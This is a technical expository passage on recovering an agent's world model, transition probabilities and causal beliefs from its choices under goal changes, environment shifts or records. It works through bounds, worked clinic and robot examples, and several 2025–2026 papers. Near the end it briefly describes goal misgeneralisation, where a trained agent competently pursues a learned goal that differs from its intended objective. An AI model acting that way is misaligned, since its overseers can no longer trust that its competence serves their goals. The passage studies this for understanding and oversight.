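Other work from 2026 varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends that approach to agents that randomize and see only part of the state. Nayebi points out that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given length, so low regret isn't enough to identify those dynamics without further structure. Ceriscioli and Mohan supply such structure by having the observer list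 the hidden variables and intervene on each one. Those interventions also reveal causal links between variables at the same moment. Nayebi notes that even a perfect model of how each state leads to the next may leave these links undetermined.

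## Recovering a transition model by changing the agent's goals

An observer who can't alter an agent's environment may still be able to give the agent instructions. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt prove that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They also show how an observer can recover this knowledge by changing the agent's goals, but not its environment, and observing its choices. The observer recovers a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action.

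### Goals made of sub-goals

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states or take a particular action, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

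A *goal-conditioned agent* takes a goal as input and acts to achieve it. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomizes, and they measure its competence by a *failure rate* δ relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 54% of the time. The same relative bound must hold for every goal up to some depth n. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's utility function in advance, because the observer sets the goal.

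### An either-or goal that reveals a probability

Consider again the robot whose machine heats up overnight, and suppose that the robot now has a thermometer. If the machine is cool in the morning and runs slow all day, it is hot the next morning 20% of the time. To recover this figure, the observer gives the robot a goal with two options:

- run the machine fast today, then run it slow on 50 cool days and have it overheat after at most 10 of them
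- run the machine slow today, then run it slow on 50 cool days and have it overheat after more than 10 of them

Today's speed only commits the robot to one of the options. After that, nothing the robot does can improve its chances. It has to get the machine cool before each trial, and every trial has the same 20% chance of overheating. The number of times the machine overheats therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the robot should pick whichever option is likelier. The observer repeats the question with other thresholds in place of 10:

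| Threshold k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.69 | slow |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.56 | slow |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.42 | fast |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.29 | fast |

The robot switches at the median of the distribution, which is 10. The observer divides this by the number of trials, 50, and gets 0.2.

The observer needs only the robot's first action, so the robot never has to carry out these goals. Bisection finds the switch in six questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, which would take 12,000 questions at six questions each.

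The algorithm printed in the paper differs from the proof in two small ways. It subtracts half a trial before dividing, which gives 0.19 here, and it starts at a threshold of 1 instead of 0. With 50 trials, it would therefore estimate the probability of an impossible transition as 0.01, while the proof's version gives 0.

The observer can recover the 90% chance of overheating at the fast speed in the same way. In the one-off mediated task, the robot's choices depended on a combination of the two probabilities, which no local intervention could separate. Here each goal counts the results of one action, so the robot's choice depends on one probability at a time.

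### How far off the estimate can be

For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof starts from the robot's guarantee, which requires any option it picks to be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the chosen option has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.474 for δ = 0.1. The switch therefore can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution.

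By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a result at least t standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²) in any distribution, and the same holds below the mean. Together with the previous limit, this means the switch lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. For N trials the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), and dividing the switch's distance from the mean by N gives the error in the estimate. The goal needs one sub-goal for the opening action and two for each trial, so its depth is n = 2N + 1.

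A goal with 50 trials has a depth of 101. With δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.075 for P = 0.5 and 0.015 for P = 0.01. The second bound is larger than P, so it doesn't show that the transition can happen. An optimal agent facing 50 trials would choose "at most 0" for any transition less likely than about 1.4%, and the observer would estimate its probability as zero. For P = 0.01, the bound falls below 0.01 only at depths above 221, and reaches 0.001 at a depth of about 22,000. An agent can therefore be very good at fairly long tasks without knowing the chance of a rare accident.

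Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, gives the same bound of 0.075 at a depth of 901. This is because the agent has to commit to one option, and it can't choose one that is less than a tenth as likely to succeed as the best one.

The paper also states that, for small δ and large n, the error scales as δ/√n plus 1/n. This looks inconsistent with the bound above, which falls only as 1/√n even when δ is zero. The appendix shows that both are right. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution, so it allows for shapes that a binomial never has. With many trials a binomial is close to a normal curve, whose median is at its mean, and a small δ moves the switch only slightly away from there. The more precise bound is

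δ√(πP(1 − P)/(8N)) + (1/2 + √(2π))/N,

where the second term allows for the thresholds being whole numbers and for the error in the normal approximation. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Depth | General bound | Bound for small δ and many trials |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.0010 |

The approximation holds only when NP(1 − P) is much greater than 1. For P = 0.01 and 50 trials, this value is about 0.5, so the faster scaling doesn't help with rare transitions.

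Both bounds can be pessimistic. With δ = 0.1, the general bound on the error in estimating the robot's 20% is 0.06, but such a robot could switch only at a threshold of 10. Even with δ = 0.5, it could switch only at 9, 10 or 11, and the estimate would be off by at most 0.02.

As with shifts, the observer recovers the model the agent acts on, whether or not it is accurate. A robot that put the chance of overheating at 25% would switch at a threshold of 12, and the observer would estimate 24%. But at a threshold of 11, this robot picks an option with a 29% chance of success over one with a 71% chance, so its δ must be at least 0.59. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer who wants to recover the agent's beliefs rather than the truth can define δ relative to the agent's own model. The theorem then applies unchanged to that model.

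### Agents that look only one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the bound divides by zero, so it guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues prove that no other algorithm could do better for *myopic* agents, whose competence extends only to the state right after their first action.

Suppose a robot is optimal at goals such as "have the machine hot tomorrow". It only needs to know which speed gives the best chance. Whatever it chooses, the observer can't rule out that every speed has the same effect, since any choice would then be optimal. The chance of the machine being hot tomorrow could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the robot's choices put no limits on any single transition probability.

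If an optimal robot trying to overheat the machine runs it fast, we can infer that the fast speed is at least as likely as the slow one to overheat it. But we can't infer the probabilities themselves, which could be 90% and 20% or 2% and 1%.

The doctor's one-off decisions revealed exact probabilities only because the observer could mix wards in any proportion. An observer who can't shift the environment has to vary something else, and with repeated trials, the observer can raise the threshold step by step.

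Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that learns to handle a wide range of long tasks must also learn a world model, even if its designers deliberately left one out. They acknowledge that, as with the theorem about shifts, the agent's policy may encode a model that the agent doesn't use for planning.

### An experiment with agents that fail some goals

The option "at most 10 out of 50" is a list of more than 13 billion sequences when written out in full. For their experiment, Richens and colleagues used a simpler algorithm in which each option is a single unbroken run, though its error bounds are weaker.

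The observer first asks one question to find out whether the probability of the transition is above or below 50%. For the 20% chance of overheating, the observer then offers the robot a choice between 50 trials in a row without overheating and k trials in a row with it. The first option has a probability of about 0.000014. Six hot results in a row are more likely than that and seven are less likely, so the robot switches to the first option at k = 7. Solving P^6.5 = (1 − P)^50 for P, the chance of overheating, gives an estimate of 0.193.

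The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. Each agent learned a model from a random walk through this environment and planned with what it had learned. The walks ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The algorithm saw only the agents' choices. These are some of the mean errors in the recovered probabilities:

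| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error at first, but it hardly changes beyond a depth of about 100. The remaining error comes mostly from the agents' own incomplete knowledge of the environment. Twenty times as much training cuts the error at depth 600 by a factor of five, which is roughly consistent with sampling error, since that falls with the square root of the amount of data.

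The paper describes the error as an average over all transitions, but the average presumably covers only those that can happen. For one action in one state, the errors in the probabilities can add up to at most 2, so their average over 20 outcomes can be at most 0.1, which is less than the 0.155 in the table. The possible outcomes have an average probability of at least 0.2, so an error of 0.031 is fairly small in comparison.

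All the agents violated the theorem's competence assumption, because at every depth and amount of training, each had a failure rate of 1 on some goal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, but the algorithm still recovered their models. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* failure rate was at most 0.04.

A small mistake can produce a failure rate close to 1, because long runs magnify it. Suppose an agent puts the chance of overheating at 25% when it is really 20%. Given a choice between aiming for 124 hot results in a row and aiming for 600 results in a row without overheating, it would choose the first, although the second is more than 10²⁸ times as likely. The worst-case failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how much such an agent knows.

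Every agent in the experiment had an explicit model by design. The results show that the algorithm can recover such a model from an agent's behavior, but leave open whether it works on agents without one.

### Competence in some places and not others

The general bound implies that an observer can make the estimate as accurate as desired by using deeper goals, as long as δ stays below some fixed value less than 1. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that this condition fails for any agent that is less than optimal, never randomizes and responds only to its current state and goal. For every δ below 1, such an agent does worse than δ allows on some goal, perhaps a very deep one, because small shortfalls compound. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate at each of 100 steps achieves only 37% over all of them.

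They propose testing one transition at a time. The observer offers the agent exactly r or exactly r + 1 occurrences of the transition in n trials. These are equally likely when P = (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the agent's choices place P between two neighbouring fractions. The observer then certifies the transition only if its true probability lies in the interval that the choices imply. For certified transitions, the error is at most

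1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67% at n = 100, compared with 5.31% from the general bound of 2025. This comparison favors their method because it leaves out the 2025 paper's faster scaling for small δ, and because the second term of their own bound doesn't shrink as n grows. If n is the depth in both formulas, as they assume, then with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 the 2025 bound is smaller than theirs beyond a depth of about 530.

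A greater drawback is that the observer must already know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, before certifying a transition. Certified transitions have small errors largely because the test discards those with larger ones. The method can therefore show where an agent's knowledge is reliable, for example in a simulator, but it can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

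It may still be useful for that purpose. In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and an agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops. They also prove that an observer needs some outside check, because one can construct a false model of the environment in which a badly performing agent's behaviour looks competent.

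### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomize. The observer now records which option the agent chooses more often, which means putting the same question several times. δ must be below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options could always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. For N trials, the error is at most

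√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Nayebi also allows the agent to choose randomly, and assumes a limit only on its average failure rate over all transitions and thresholds. The observer adds up the agent's probability of choosing "more than k" at every threshold, subtracts a half and divides by the number of trials. For the optimal robot, this gives (10 − 0.5)/50 = 0.19. A few bad answers change the sum only slightly, but the guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average error over all transitions. If every transition had P = 0.5, then 50 trials and an average failure rate of 0.01 would bound this average error by about 0.2, plus a term of order 1/50.

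Surprisingly, the bound that Cifuentes gives for randomizing agents also holds unchanged for agents that see only part of the state. Suppose the robot loses its thermometer, but the observer's goals still refer to hot and cool days. The robot could pick a speed at random every day, and it would eventually have run the machine slow on 50 cool days, with a 20% chance of overheating after each. It needs to know the 20% to choose the right option at the start, but after that it could achieve the goal without any more information, and without ever finding out that it had.

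This is possible because the goals are defined over the true states and have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow progress were penalised. If the goals depended only on what the robot can observe, a robot that observed nothing could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Nayebi can therefore hold that low regret doesn't identify hidden dynamics, because that claim concerns behaviour that can be judged from observations.

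Nayebi shows that an observer can in that case recover how likely the agent thinks a sequence of actions is to produce certain observations. An even bet on the result reveals only whether the agent puts the chance above or below one half. The observer therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced and an optimal agent, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. If the agent's average failure rate is 0.01, this bound rises to 0.15.

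Finally, Cifuentes weakens the requirement that the agent be good at so many complicated goals. The agent only needs to be good at goals with two options, each a single sequence, like the unbroken runs in the 2025 experiment. The error then falls as log(n)/n, which is eventually faster than 1/√n. For an optimal agent and P = 0.5, however, the new bound is 0.16 at 50 trials, compared with 0.07 for the general bound, and it becomes the smaller of the two only at about 680 trials.

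For goals about 100 sub-goals deep and δ = 0.1, the costs are as follows:

| Agent | Goals | δ must be below | Bound for P = 0.5 | Bound for P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never randomizes, sees the state | counts over 50 trials | 1 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| may randomize or see only part of the state | counts over 50 trials | 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.049 |
| never randomizes, sees the state | two unbroken runs | 0.5 | over 0.5 | over 0.5 |

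### What a transition model leaves out

A transition model contains the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may not determine which of the environment's variables cause which. For example, suppose the two doctors in the clinic can now see each patient's diseases, and one of their actions is to call the next patient. They disagree about the direction of the arrow between X and Y, but they agree on how likely the next patient is to have each combination of diseases.

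Their transition models are identical, so they can make the same optimal plans for any goal defined in terms of actions and patients' diseases. No choice of goals would reveal which of them is right. Their predictions differ only if someone else intervenes, for example when a public health campaign prevents X.

Richens and colleagues use an argument of this kind to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They suggest that abilities may form a hierarchy according to how much causal knowledge each requires. In one respect, though, goals reveal more than shifts, because a goal can involve any part of the state, including the unnoticed rash that the theorem about shifts does not cover.

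Whether an observer can tell which way the arrow between X and Y points depends on what the agent can do. If the doctors could vaccinate everyone in the waiting room against X before calling the next patient, their transition models would have to include the result. An observer who knew that the vaccine acts only on X could then infer the arrow's direction from whether vaccination changes the rate of Y. Causes that take time to act are also easier to recover, because today's temperature can't affect yesterday's speed. The gap concerns variables that influence each other within a single step and that the agent can't change separately.

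Nayebi proves that even a perfect transition model doesn't generally determine *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose the machine has a 90% chance of overheating at the fast speed and a 20% chance at the slow speed, and that it ran fast yesterday and is hot today. If it would overheat at the slow speed only on days when it would also overheat at the fast speed, the chance that it would be hot today had it run slow is 0.2/0.9, or 22%. If the two sets of days overlap as little as possible, on 10% of all days, the chance is 0.1/0.9, or 11%. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. A causal Bayesian network recovered from shifts doesn't settle this question either.

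## What can be inferred when the shifts cannot be chosen

An observer often cannot change an agent's environment or goals. For example, a hospital that wants to know what a doctor believes may have only her case files, or notes from the few wards where she happened to work. Such evidence usually fits many causal models, but it can still rule some out, and it sometimes shows what the doctor would do in a ward she has never seen.

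### What a handful of decisions rules out

Suppose the observer knows the clinic's utilities and has seen the doctor's decisions under the four shifts that force one disease to a fixed value. She withheld treatment under do(X = 0), so she must think that fewer than 80% of patients would have Y if nobody had X. She also withheld it under do(Y = 0), so she must think that fewer than two thirds would have X if nobody had Y. The observer learns nothing from her decisions to treat under do(X = 1) and do(Y = 1), because treatment helps every patient with at least one disease.

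These limits are loose. The true figures are 30% and 40%, and the colleague who believes that Y causes X would put them at 50% and 16%. Data from the unshifted clinic can't separate the two doctors either, but some mixed wards can:

| Target | Reference | Switch if X causes Y | Switch if Y causes X |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | both diseases | 0.706 | 0.800 |
| do(X = 1) | neither disease | 0.435 | 0.500 |
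| do(Y = 0) | both diseases | 0.789 | 0.664 |
| do(Y = 1) | neither disease | 0.571 | 0.488 |

The doctors disagree only when the proportion of patients under the target intervention lies between the two switches. If the files happened to include a ward that mixed do(X = 0) with its reference in a random proportion, there would be a 9% chance that it distinguished the two doctors.

Unmixed interventions are even less likely to help. Of the sixteen combinations of local interventions on X and Y, only the one that prevents Y in everyone and flips X separates the doctors. By the correct model, 60% of patients then have X and the gain from treating is −0.04, while by the colleague's model 84% have X and the gain is 0.10.

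Two well-placed wards can be enough to distinguish the doctor's belief from her colleague's. Suppose that half the patients in one ward and three quarters in another had the drug that prevents X, while the rest had both diseases. If the doctor treated in the first ward and withheld treatment in the second, the fraction at which she switches lies between 0.5 and 0.75. She must then believe that at most 40% of patients would have Y without X, which excludes the colleague's 50%.

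### Predicting choices from records

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer who has only records from before a shift can predict about an agent's choices after it. Their two main assumptions are that the agent maximizes expected utility according to some causal world model, and that this model is correct about the effects of each decision in the original environment. They call the second assumption *grounding*.

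The observer's records include the utility each decision produced, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the observer doesn't need to know the formula for utility. Bellot and colleagues also allow for hidden common causes, which Richens and Everitt exclude.

The first assumption would mean little without the second, because some world model and utility function will fit even an agent that acts at random, as Richens and colleagues note in *General agents contain world models*. People satisfy the first assumption only in part. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a test of whether people's stated beliefs fit a causal graph, or a mixture of graphs, and conclude that a substantial part of the variation remains unexplained.

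Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called tablets and injections. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. The AI knows how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the high level. The paper gives two models that fit the same records:

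| Type | Usual blood pressure | What works, as recorded | What works at high pressure, model 1 | What works at high pressure, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | injections | injections | injections |
| 2 | low | injections | neither | tablets |
| 3 | low | tablets | injections | tablets |
| 4 | high | both | both | both |
| 5 | low | neither | injections | tablets |

For patients on the other drug, model 1 gives injections an 80% success rate and tablets 20%. Model 2 gives injections 40% and tablets 80%. An AI using model 1 would therefore choose injections, and one using model 2 would choose tablets. We can't tell from the records which model the AI has, because 60% of patients usually have low blood pressure and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is high.

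### The main bound

The bound comes from assuming the worst about these unseen responses. Let π be the proportion of patients in the records who already have the value that the shift will impose. Among those patients, let m₁ and m₂ be the average utilities of the first and second options. In the worst case for the first option, everyone else would score 0 on it and 1 on the second. The first option's advantage after the shift is therefore at least

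π(m₁ − m₂) − (1 − π).

This version applies when the agent observes nothing before choosing and its decision doesn't affect the shifted variable. If the result is positive, the agent will not choose the second option. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is exact, so if no alternative gives a positive result, the second option is best under some model that fits the records.

In the medical example, π is 0.4. Among patients with high blood pressure, injections always work and tablets work half the time. The advantage of injections is at least 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the advantage of tablets is at least 0.4 × (−0.5) − 0.6 = −0.8. Neither lower bound is positive, so the observer can't predict the choice. Model 2 is the worst case for injections, with an advantage of exactly −0.4.

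If 80% of patients had high blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well among them, the bound for injections would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the AI would have to choose injections. In general, the bound is positive only if

m₁ − m₂ > (1 − π)/π.

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the left side can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore useful only if the shift gives every patient a value that more than half of them already have. This excludes shifts that make a rare condition universal, which are often the ones an observer most wants to know about.

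The full theorem covers agents that observe something before choosing. Let r be the proportion of patients who have both the imposed value and the symptom that the agent sees, and let m now be the average utility among them. The observer can rule out the second option exactly when, for some first option,

m₁r₁/(r₁ + 1 − π₁) − (m₂r₂ + 1 − π₂)/(r₂ + 1 − π₂) > 0,

where the subscripts show which option the records concern. A rare symptom makes prediction harder. Suppose 80% of patients have high blood pressure and a quarter of those have a headache, so r is 0.2. The other 20% of patients might all develop headaches when their blood pressure rises, and they would then make up half of the patients with headaches. The bound can't be positive, however well injections have worked.

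### Records without experiments

The quantities in the bound describe what happened after each decision and don't depend on which option the agent preferred. Grounding connects them to the agent's beliefs. The bound thus predicts what any agent that knew its original environment would do, but it can't distinguish between such agents.

The inference also requires records of the agent taking every option. An optimal doctor treats every patient in the unshifted clinic, so her files would contain no untreated patients. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the agent sometimes tried each option, perhaps while it was still learning.

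Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, shows that a model can learn false causal links when actions don't vary. If two cars always start moving when a light turns green, a program trained on recordings may conclude that one car should move because the other does. Ghosh's "implicit causal world model" is a simulator trained on recordings of several agents, and it is meant to capture how the environment works, not what an agent believes. In three coordination tasks, Ghosh replaced some of the expert agents' actions with random ones, and errors in the recovered causal structure fell as the random share grew. Across 1,240 trained models, this share also explained the link between more accurate causal graphs and better predictions.

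### What extra assumptions buy

Suppose the clinic's files list the diseases and scores of both treated and untreated patients, and the observer wants to predict the doctor's decision under do(X = 0). 60% of the patients lack X, and these patients score 0.15 on average if treated and 0.4 if not. The advantage of withholding treatment is therefore at least 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.25. Because this lower bound is negative, the observer can't predict the decision, although the doctor and her colleague would both withhold treatment.

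The bound is this weak because some hidden factor might make patients with X respond unexpectedly to treatment once X is gone. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the observer can assume that, given some recorded variable, no hidden factor affects both the shifted variable and the utility. In the clinic that variable is Y, because the scores depend only on the treatment and the two diseases.

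The observer then knows that the gain from treating is −0.4 for a healthy patient and 0.1 for a patient with only Y. The only unknown is how many patients would have Y after the drug. The 18% who have Y without X would still have it, and anywhere from none to all of the 40% who have X might have it too. So between 18% and 58% of patients would have Y, and the average gain from treating would be between −0.31 and −0.11.

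Further assumptions narrow the range again. The last column is for the ward where three quarters of the patients have had the drug and a quarter have both diseases:

| What the observer assumes | Gain from treating under do(X = 0) | Decision under do(X = 0) | Decision in the mixed ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| grounding only | −0.55 to 0.25 | unknown | unknown |
| scores depend only on treatment, X and Y | −0.31 to −0.11 | withhold | unknown |
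| also, X and Y have no hidden common cause | −0.25 or −0.15 | withhold | unknown |
| also, X causes Y | −0.25 | withhold | withhold |

The second row shows why the two doctors agreed under all four shifts that force a single disease. The same calculation gives a gain of 0.33 to 0.57 under do(X = 1), −0.35 to −0.05 under do(Y = 0), and 0.26 to 0.51 under do(Y = 1). None of these ranges includes zero, so any optimal doctor who knows the joint distribution and the utilities must make the same four decisions, whatever she believes about causes. An observer who already has the records and knows that the doctor has learned from them gets no new information from those decisions.

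A ward can reveal her causal beliefs only if the range includes zero. For mixtures of do(X = 0) with patients who have both diseases, the range includes zero when between 66% and 85% of patients have had the drug. An observer who can arrange only one or two tests should choose mixtures between those percentages.

The assumptions have to hold in the agent's model as well as in the world. The colleague is grounded, since she knows exactly what treatment does in the unshifted clinic. But an observer who knew that X causes Y, and wrongly assumed that she knew it too, would expect her to withhold treatment in the mixed ward, when she would actually treat. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent about such facts so that it can update its model.

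### Records from several environments

Suppose the observer again assumes only grounding and wants to predict the doctor's decision in a ward where everyone has both diseases. In the unshifted clinic, 32% of patients have both, and treating them is better by 0.6. The bound for treating is 0.32 × 0.6 − 0.68 = −0.49, which doesn't determine the doctor's decision.

Adding files from a ward where everyone had X raises the bound to 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28, because 80% of patients there had both diseases, so the doctor must treat. Files from a ward where everyone had Y would raise it only to −0.36, because just 40% of patients there had both. The most useful records come from environments where the combination of interest is already common.

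Bellot and colleagues prove that additional environments never weaken the bound, as long as the agent is grounded in each of them. The observer can also combine environments, taking the lowest possible value of one option from one environment and the highest possible value of the other option from another. They argue that the combined bound cannot be improved, but their argument covers only two environments.

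### Where the bounds become trivial

An observer may know that a new hospital's patients differ in blood pressure without knowing why. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only which variables a shift affects can't use records to rule out any decision. The difference in expected utility between any two options could be anything from −1 to 1.

Data on what the agent observes in the new environment help a little. Suppose 90% of the new hospital's patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in the records. For a patient with high blood pressure, the advantage of injections is then at least −0.55, while the bound for tablets is still −1. These bounds are weaker than the −0.4 and −0.8 for the drug that fixed everyone's blood pressure, and they may not be the best possible.

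Errors in the agent's knowledge also widen the range. Bellot and colleagues report bounds of −0.55 and −0.88 for the drug example when the agent's probability for any event in the original environment can be off by up to 0.1. They found these bounds by random sampling, which can miss the worst cases. Direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

An observer can infer even less from records about some counterfactual beliefs. Suppose an AI is fair to a patient if, by its own model, the patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Nobody observes the same patient in both groups. Bellot and colleagues show that the range of possible differences between the two outcomes always has width 1 and includes zero, so an observer can never conclude that an AI believes it is being unfair.

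The paper also gives limits on how much harm an AI believes its decisions cause. A treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better on the alternative. The printed limits can't be right, because they imply that every patient is harmed when both treatments always work. The standard limits for two yes-or-no outcomes are useful, though. In the original medical example, tablets work for 40% of patients and injections for 60%, so under these limits the AI could believe that injections harm between 0% and 40% of patients compared with tablets.

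### What partial robustness reveals

Richens and Everitt require good decisions under every mixture of local interventions, but we can still infer part of the causal graph from a doctor who decides well under only some of them. For example, if she decides well in every mixture of wards where X is fixed, but badly whenever Y alone is fixed, we can infer from her choices that X causes Y.

The observer has to work back through the graph from the utility, so recovering a remote cause, such as the contaminated water, requires a more robust agent. An agent that copes with only some shifts is therefore more likely to reveal the part of the graph closest to the utility. The observer also needs to know which shifts the agent copes with, because a decision under any other shift may reflect a mistake instead of a belief.

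Sometimes an agent's choices leave a whole set of models that fit. Suppose the doctor can handle only mixtures of do(X = 0) and do(X = 1), and she stops treating when 67.5% of patients have had X prevented. The observer doesn't know the gain at either end, so the switch gives only the ratio between them. Write p₀ for the rate of Y when nobody has X, and p₁ for the rate when everyone does. The utilities and the switch then imply that

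p₀ = 0.608 − 0.385p₁.

The true rates, 0.3 and 0.8, satisfy this equation. But so does a rate of 0.44 in both wards, which would mean that X has no effect on Y.

Adding the clinic's records solves the problem if there are no hidden common causes. Only two models then fit the joint distribution. The model in which Y causes X predicts a switch at 72.7%, so the observed switch at 67.5% shows that the doctor believes X causes Y. Neither the records nor this restricted set of shifts would be enough on its own to identify the direction of causation.

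### Learning from how often an agent errs

An agent that makes regular mistakes can reveal more in a single ward than a perfect one. In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen consider a decision maker who doesn't always choose the best-looking action but chooses it most often. A common version of this idea is the *logit* rule, under which the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with its expected advantage. For a doctor who expects a gain of g from treating, the chance that she treats might be

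1/(1 + e^(−g/0.1)).

Under do(X = 0), the doctor with the correct model expects a gain of −0.25 and would treat 8% of the time. Her colleague expects −0.15 and would treat 18% of the time. A few hundred decisions in this ward would usually tell them apart, whereas optimal versions of both doctors would behave identically there because neither would ever treat. The observer could check the value 0.1, which controls how often the doctor errs, in wards where both diseases are fixed and the gain is known.

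This method is still limited when the observer only has choices based on one dataset. Ambuehl and colleagues report that when utilities are known, choices are logit and the graph has no v-colliders, such choices narrow the decision maker's graph to a class that Ellis and Thysen call prediction-equivalent. Ellis and Thysen therefore vary the data the decision maker sees. In their example, a drug company infers a doctor's causal model from how often she chooses each treatment after seeing different datasets.

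The inference also depends on how the agent makes mistakes. A doctor who believes that Y causes X but is reluctant to prescribe might treat 8% of the time under do(X = 0), and an observer using the logit rule would conclude that she believes X causes Y.

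## When the agent's objective or its trust in the shift is unknown

So far, the observer has usually known the doctor's utilities, and the doctor has believed what she heard about each ward. An observer studying an agent that someone else trained may not be able to rely on either assumption.

A choice depends on beliefs and desires together, so an observer who is wrong about one will misread the other. Suppose two doctors withhold treatment in the ward where nobody has X. One thinks 30% of the patients have Y and that treating a patient with Y gains 0.1. The other thinks 75% have Y and that treating a patient with Y loses 0.2. They agree treating a healthy patient loses 0.4. Both calculate an expected gain of −0.25 from treating, so they switch to treating at the same point, 0.706, when the observer mixes in patients who have both diseases.

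Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map wrongly labels a highway as the destination. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, and an observer who assumed the map was right would conclude that the drone's goal was to leave the pizza there. Levine notes that behaviour doesn't reveal both a goal and a world model without further assumptions.

### What a wrong utility does

Suppose the observer believes that treating a patient with Y alone gains 0.3, when the doctor's figure is 0.1. The doctor behaves as before, so the observer measures the same four indifference points. The values of A also stay the same, because neither reference ward contains patients with Y alone. The mistake matters only in the last step, when the observer converts A into a probability:

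| Target | A | Probability recovered with the correct gain, 0.1 | Probability recovered with the wrong gain, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | −0.25 | P(Y=1) = 0.3 | P(Y=1) = 0.21 |
| do(X = 1) | 0.52 | P(Y=1) = 0.8 | P(Y=1) = 0.8 |
| do(Y = 0) | −0.16 | P(X=1) = 0.4 | P(X=1) = 0.4 |
| do(Y = 1) | 0.30 | P(X=1) = 0.4 | P(X=1) = 0 |

According to the figures in the last column, X makes Y more common and Y prevents X. An observer can tell from this impossible cycle that something is wrong, but only by making a comparison that Richens and Everitt's algorithm for two variables skips.

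Some errors produce no cycle. If the observer thought that treating a patient with Y alone lost 0.2125, they would calculate the rate of Y as 80% with or without X, and the rate of X as 40% when nobody had Y and 63% when everybody did. They would conclude that Y causes X, and no contradiction would reveal the error.

The observer can detect both mistakes by trying another reference. The doctor treats in a ward where every patient has Y alone, so treating those patients can't be a loss. When the observer mixes that ward with do(X = 0), the doctor switches at 0.286. An observer who assumed a gain of 0.3 would calculate that A = −0.75, although no patient loses more than 0.4 from treatment.

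Other errors don't affect the recovered probabilities, which depend only on the ratios between gains. Doubling every utility preserves those ratios, and adding the same amount to the utility of both decisions leaves the gains unchanged. This lets Richens and Everitt rescale utilities to run from 0 to 1.

An observer of a trained system would probably start from the training objective, but the agent may have learned a different goal that happened to agree with that objective during training (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls it *goal misgeneralisation* when the agent then pursues that goal competently in new environments and does very badly by the intended objective.

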